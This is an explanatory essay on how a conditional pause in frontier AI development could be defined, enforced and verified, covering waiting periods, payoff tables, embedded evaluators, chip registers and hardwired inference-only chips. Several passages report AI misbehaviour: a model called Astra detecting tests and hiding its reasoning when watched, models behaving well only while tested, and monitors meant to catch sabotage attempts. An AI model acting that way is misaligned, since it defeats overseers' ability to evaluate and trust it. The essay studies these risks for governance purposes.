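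Nobody knows yet who would judge the evidence. OpenAI's proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

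A reviewer with little power would be easy to satisfy. Mowshowitz makes this point about risk reports, which resemble safety cases. He doubts a law could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He cites Anthropic, which he says wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept another for actual use.

### A legal waiting period

Amodei prefers to limit the speed of AI development. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. Diario TI adds that a qualified agency could extend the period. If the agency did nothing, the developer could then use the model for that purpose, regardless of what its researchers had found.

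Because an agency could extend the restriction, this is more than a time-limited pause. An agency that found signs of deception on day 50 could keep the restriction in place, an option missing from Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day rule. But the agency would have to find the problem, understand it and issue an order before the deadline. The company knows the model best, and it would have an interest in the 60 days passing without problems coming to light.

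Repeated waits could add up to a useful delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of models. With one wait per generation, 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would delay dangerous self-improvement by that much only if developers could not do equally good research with the previous model while they waited.

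Amodei's other proposal would block models whose safety lags behind their capability, and a qualified agency would set the thresholds. He prefers this to a compute cap. Reports of his proposal describe a power to block work, so a developer could probably continue until the regulator objected.

| Proposal | What has to happen | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinated pausing** | Developers reach safety thresholds | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Work stays paused |
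| **PauseAI** | Technical and democratic agreement that AI can be safe | Not named | Work stays paused, apart from approved runs |
| **2025 superintelligence statement** | Scientific consensus and public support | Not named | The prohibition continues |
| **Scher and colleagues** | Working alignment methods, misuse controls and a global project | Presumably the signatories | The limits continue |
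| **Finke** | Members accept conditions from a new organisation | Member governments | The agreement apparently ends after five years |
| **Pachocki** | A milestone in monitoring | Developers jointly; details open | Developers stay within the limit |
| **Altman and Brockman** | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Left open | Developers stay within the limit |
| **Amodei, waiting period** | 60 to 90 days pass | An agency can extend it | The restriction ends |
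| **Amodei, capability thresholds** | Safety improves to match capability | A regulator | Work probably continues |

If a pause continues by default, the developer has to produce evidence that work can safely resume, and bears the losses from any delay. If work restarts by default, the regulator has to find evidence that it is unsafe, and the public bears the risk of a mistake. Developers understand their own models much better than regulators do, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on them, at least for the most dangerous steps.

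### From a measurement to a decision

Suppose several developers adopt Pachocki's idea and set their first limit at, for example, a log-perplexity of 0.70 on test data that an outside body keeps secret. One developer trains a few small models and forecasts that its next large run will reach 0.69. It has to postpone that run, but it can keep training models that it expects to score above 0.70, because a higher score indicates a less capable model.

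The agreed milestone is a monitor that misses no more than one in 1,000 attempts at sabotage. Outside testers set up 3,000 attempts, and the monitor catches them all. A monitor that missed exactly one in 1,000 would catch all 3,000 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result is good evidence that the monitor meets the standard.

In a safety case, the developer must argue that the 3,000 attempts resemble what a real model would try, and must explain what staff will do after an alarm. Independent critics look for flaws in the argument. Reviewers then approve the run, refuse it or ask for more evidence. If they approve it, the limit moves to 0.66, and the step after that has a harder milestone.

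A company could game this measurement by making its model look worse, the opposite of ordinary cheating on tests. It could train on less code of the kind in the test set, or use longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If each token covered 10 per cent more text, the same predictions that scored 0.70 would score 0.77. Measuring the score per character would prevent the second trick. But a company could still stay within the limit in pretraining and make the model far more capable afterwards.

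A developer could also cheat by repeating the monitor test and reporting only the best result. A monitor at the boundary has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect result on each attempt, so 14 attempts would give the developer about an even chance of getting at least one. The rules would need to make the developer register each attempt in advance and disclose all the results.

A pause can end too early even when the safety test is honest. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards. Nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions, though many got some. In a later public challenge, several people got all ten within five days. Reviewers who relied on the first result would have approved a system that determined outsiders could soon defeat. The risk is greater with models that recognise a test, since they may behave well only while they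 are being tested.

A standard can also be too strict for anyone to meet. A monitor ten times better than the milestone requires would still fail about a quarter of the time, by missing at least one of 3,000 attempts. If a cautious reviewer demanded a miss rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts. Reviewers also have a personal reason to refuse approval, because the public will blame them for a disaster but hardly notice if a useful model is never built.

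A review date can limit such delays without putting a time limit on the pause. The reviewers might have to publish a reasoned decision within 90 days of each application and reconsider the milestone every year. Missing the date should have consequences for the reviewers, such as losing the case to a more senior body. Silence should not count as approval, because an understaffed agency would then let dangerous runs through. But if silence had no consequence, developers could wait as long as the biologists whose experiments stayed suspended after American officials missed their 2025 deadline.

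An appeal would let a second panel correct a refusal based on a mistake or on a standard the first panel invented after the fact. Outside scientists would need the same right to challenge an approval, because otherwise appeals could only loosen the rules. They would have to bring their challenge before training began, because deleting a finished model would not remove stolen copies, and its developers would keep what they had learned from building it.

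## Making a pause hold and checking it

A slowdown caused by a lack of capital needs no enforcement while the shortage lasts, because developers cannot train models without money for chips. A company that finds new money can speed up without breaking any promise. A deliberate pause has to hold even when money is available, and the reward for breaking it tends to grow. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. To earn that back, frontier developers have to outpace their competitors, which is easiest while those competitors are paused.

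### Two developers and one pause

Suppose two developers, A and B, decide each quarter whether to pause or continue. The payoffs below are in billions of dollars per quarter and are only illustrative.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 14 |
| **A continues** | A gets 14, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

A and B both prefer a joint pause to a race, in which an accident could ruin both. But A earns 4 more by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 14 instead of 10 if B pauses, and 6 instead of 2 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and each gets 6. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because A would gain by continuing even if it were certain that B would pause.

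A penalty changes the result if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds $4 billion a quarter. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $8 billion a quarter. With a 10 per cent chance, it has to exceed $40 billion, which few courts would impose. If better algorithms then raise the payoff for continuing alone from $14 billion to $20 billion a quarter, the expected penalty needed rises from $4 billion to $10 billion.

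A law can impose the penalty on both developers at once, so neither has to stop first. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary mandate that might require companies to use all their compute for customer inference. The group regards this as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming training. But an American law would not bind a Chinese developer, and the table applies equally if A and B are countries.

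Without a law, each developer can promise to pause for as long as the other does. A developer that secretly restarts gains 4 for every quarter it stays hidden and loses 4 for every quarter of open racing after it is discovered. With eight quarters of the pause left, it comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than four. The promise weakens as a known end date approaches. If discovery takes two quarters, cheating is worthwhile once fewer than four remain, and a rival that foresees this may restart even earlier. An exit condition without a date reduces this problem, at least until developers can see they are about to meet it.

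Gan reaches a similar result for two countries. In his example, an agreement is worth keeping only while each country would have at least 6.89 months to respond to a secret restart. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, they gain more from cooperating, and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. That is still much shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses.

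### Seoul and Anthropic's revised policy

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

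Each company set its own thresholds under the commitments. Most of the large American developers published a policy in time, but several other signatories did not, and xAI produced only a draft, which it finalised about six months later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published details of the model's safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. Nobody was responsible for deciding who was right, and the commitments carried no penalty, so a company that broke them risked only bad publicity.

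*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a clause OpenAI added to its policy in 2025 that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. If five developers had such a clause, a release by one careless company could let all of them relax their safeguards.

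Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version drops that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. It added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the strongest security measures required government help, and that governments had been slow to regulate. It promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports instead.

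Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as it was about to require one. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

The payoff table supports Anthropic's reasoning, since a developer that pauses alone gets the worst result. But the new condition would rarely apply if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November without requiring anything of its rivals, so a company may pause even when its policy doesn't oblige it to. Rivals can't rely on such a decision in advance, however, so it gives them little reason to pause too.

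### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed **embedded evaluators**, outside researchers who work inside a developer. He promised them employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

Anthropic has come closest to keeping this promise. It gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

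The main weakness is that there are too few researchers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

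OpenAI's terms have been tighter. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to its summer pilot, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the groups could not independently disclose what it had removed.

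On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says the access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators can't see the company's internal chat, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

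Companies have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators broad access, because an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. But an evaluator who can read internal messages and see which jobs are running would probably notice a forbidden training run or a safeguard that staff had switched off, both of which an evaluator confined to one project might miss.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes using inspectors from both the United States and China. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. This access would probably let them check compliance with detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing research on their own. But each government would have to let a rival's inspectors see its most valuable technology.

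A licensed auditor would visit from time to time instead of working inside the company. The government would approve the auditor and could withdraw its licence for careless work, so the auditor would risk more than losing a client. Financial auditing offers a model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI might exclude Accenture. Auditors can compare a company's records with its promises, but they can miss work that nobody recorded. Mowshowitz warns that an audit achieves little if nobody has to act on its findings.

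### Chips and training runs

Governments that don't trust each other's auditors can count hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of AI chips that records each change of owner, with identity checks on buyers. Chips could also have built-in limits on computation or need a renewable licence to keep working, though some of these mechanisms are not ready for use. A register can reveal that many chips are missing, but not how owners are using the rest.

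Monitoring the chips in use can help check that a pause on training is holding. Training and inference use chips differently, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for hidden training in the chips' operating data. A developer might learn to disguise its training, however. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if governments stopped trusting the monitors, they could switch off their chips as a last resort and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but they would lose the income from running existing models.

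Cloud companies can already refuse service to a customer who breaks the rules. It is much less practical to limit the speed of connections between chips so that nobody can combine enough of them for a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chips with this limit don't exist yet and that distributed training is making the idea less useful. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

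These methods mainly show whether work has stopped. Ending a conditional pause also requires evidence that developers have met the exit condition. If that condition is a monitor that catches sabotage, for example, a chip register can't show whether the monitor works. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification broadly enough to include both kinds of evidence, such as the amount of compute in a training run and the results of safety tests.

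| Means of checking | What it can detect | What it can miss | Use for the exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Forbidden runs, skipped procedures, weak safeguards | Work outside their access or after they leave | High, if they can test models freely |
| **Licensed audits** | Records that contradict a company's claims | Unrecorded work and changes between visits | Moderate |
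| **Chip registers** | Missing or undeclared chips | What the registered chips are doing | Almost none |
| **Monitoring of training runs** | Large runs on known chips | Secret data centres, small runs, better algorithms | Low |

Safety tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Even if inspectors were certain that a pause was holding, test results like these would give them no basis for ending it.

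### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a **hardwired pause**, which would replace chips that can train frontier models with chips that can only run approved ones. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, argue that it could last a decade or more. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, provided that each can check the other.
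2. Governments register nearly all existing training-capable chips and monitor them for forbidden training.
3. Factories stop making training-capable chips and switch to inference-only ones.
4. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones.

Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, while inference leaves them unchanged. A manufacturer can therefore build an approved model's weights into a chip's circuits, which makes the chip fast at running that model and impractical for training another. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. During a long pause, they would stay useful for years. Scientists could still use chips capable of training for declared research at internationally governed sites.

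The plan relies on a few bottlenecks in chip production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian adds that existing chips have extensive paperwork, since companies declare such expensive equipment to reduce their taxes. He estimates that training Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide.

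This design would enforce the pause through a shortage of training chips instead of relying on a promise. A government that changed its mind in the sixth year would have few chips to train on and would need years to build more. There would also be little compute overhang, because new chips could not be used for training. But developers that met the exit condition early would also have to wait for new hardware. The pause would be easiest to break in the first years, when nearly all the old chips would still work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that existing chips will remain in operation for a substantial period even if all new ones have built-in controls.

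Better algorithms are a larger problem. If training efficiency improved 3x a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years, 400 after five and two after ten. At Gundlach's low estimate of 1.6x a year, it would still need about 900 after ten years. Progress would probably slow without large experiments, and a cheater trying to surpass Astra would need more chips than one trying to match it. Even so, a ten-year pause looks plausible only if algorithmic progress falls well below its recent rate. *Is a pause enforceable*, which introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every enforcement policy may fail once dangerous training runs become small enough.

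Governments could also restrict algorithmic research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how they might check compliance. Classifiers would scan the prompts, tool use and outputs of AI systems to detect forbidden work. Because inference needs few chips, the classifiers would have to cover almost every relevant data centre, and users would lose much of their privacy.

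Approved models could also become more capable without new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can get frontier-level results from weaker models by using more compute on each answer, for example by having the model try many times. A hardwired pause would make that compute cheap and plentiful, so it would need to limit how people use the chips as well as limiting training.

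### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's uranium stockpile and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. These limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond if it broke the deal. This interval is called **breakout time**. A September 2026 proposal applies the idea to AI, where breakout time would be the time a skilled and well-funded team needs to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, meaning models that can improve themselves without human help or help someone create a deadly new virus.

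The target is two to three years. Estimates for AI are so uncertain that the true figure might be much shorter, and the proposal aims for at least one year in practice. The permitted level therefore has to be well below the dangerous one. It also has to account for existing models helping researchers, which would probably make the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI quicker than the fifth before it.

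Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the limit on capability or the limit on how many chips each organisation may hold. If the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, doubling the breakout time from one year to two means cutting the chips available to a cheater to a quarter, and tripling it means cutting them to a ninth. If someone published a better algorithm, regulators would tighten one of the limits, if necessary by ordering companies to delete the weights of their best models.

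A pause may need to start with deleting model weights. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace. That makes the breakout time already too short, so the proposal favours destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. No company would do that willingly, and inspectors could hardly prove that it had kept no copy. Nor could any authority reduce the available capability below that of publicly available models, which are six to eight months behind.

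Unlike a fixed cap on compute, a limit based on breakout time adjusts to progress in algorithms. But breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because nobody can measure how far a model is from improving itself. Two honest experts might disagree by years about the same model. Technical limits also could not keep the parties in the Iran deal. The United States left in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

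### Countries outside the agreement

Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop four more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty's record is somewhat better than that suggests, because three of the four, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined, and Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty took effect. Only North Korea joined, and it left before testing a weapon. The treaty worked much better on members than on outsiders, so an AI pause would have a serious problem if an outsider had enough chips.

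The hardwired pause assumes that China takes part, and China is the country whose absence would matter most. Fithian says China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone and still needs foreign components for its chip industry. The countries that control the supply chain could therefore slow China down considerably, but he thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. Smaller countries would have more trouble building a rival chip industry, though they might not need one if training became cheap enough.

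The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* questions whether anyone can verify frontier capability. It describes a June 2026 US order that made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, even though the vulnerability that had caused concern could already be reproduced in rival systems. This objection is strong against limits on what models can do, including breakout time, but weaker against limits on hardware, because inspectors can count chips without knowing how capable a model is.

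### Who gains power from a pause

A pause protects the companies that are ahead when it begins. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and shape it in ways that "prevent competition". Even if their motives are good, a ten-year ban on training better models would leave the owners of the approved models with no new competitors. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments stop them from exploiting their position.

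Governments would gain power too. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, one participant argues that committees have done good only when their subject was uncontroversial or out of the public eye, and an AI pause would be neither. Under a hardwired pause, the body that approved models would decide which ones most people could use, and manufacturers would build those models into chips that last for years. If someone found a serious fault in an approved model, a software update could add a filter but not change the weights in the circuits.

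Governments could limit the companies' power by making them license approved models to several chipmakers at regulated prices. They could limit their own power by letting independent scientists challenge an approval before production began. Both measures would need to be in place before the factories switched over, because afterwards the owners of the approved models would have a lot of money to spend opposing them.
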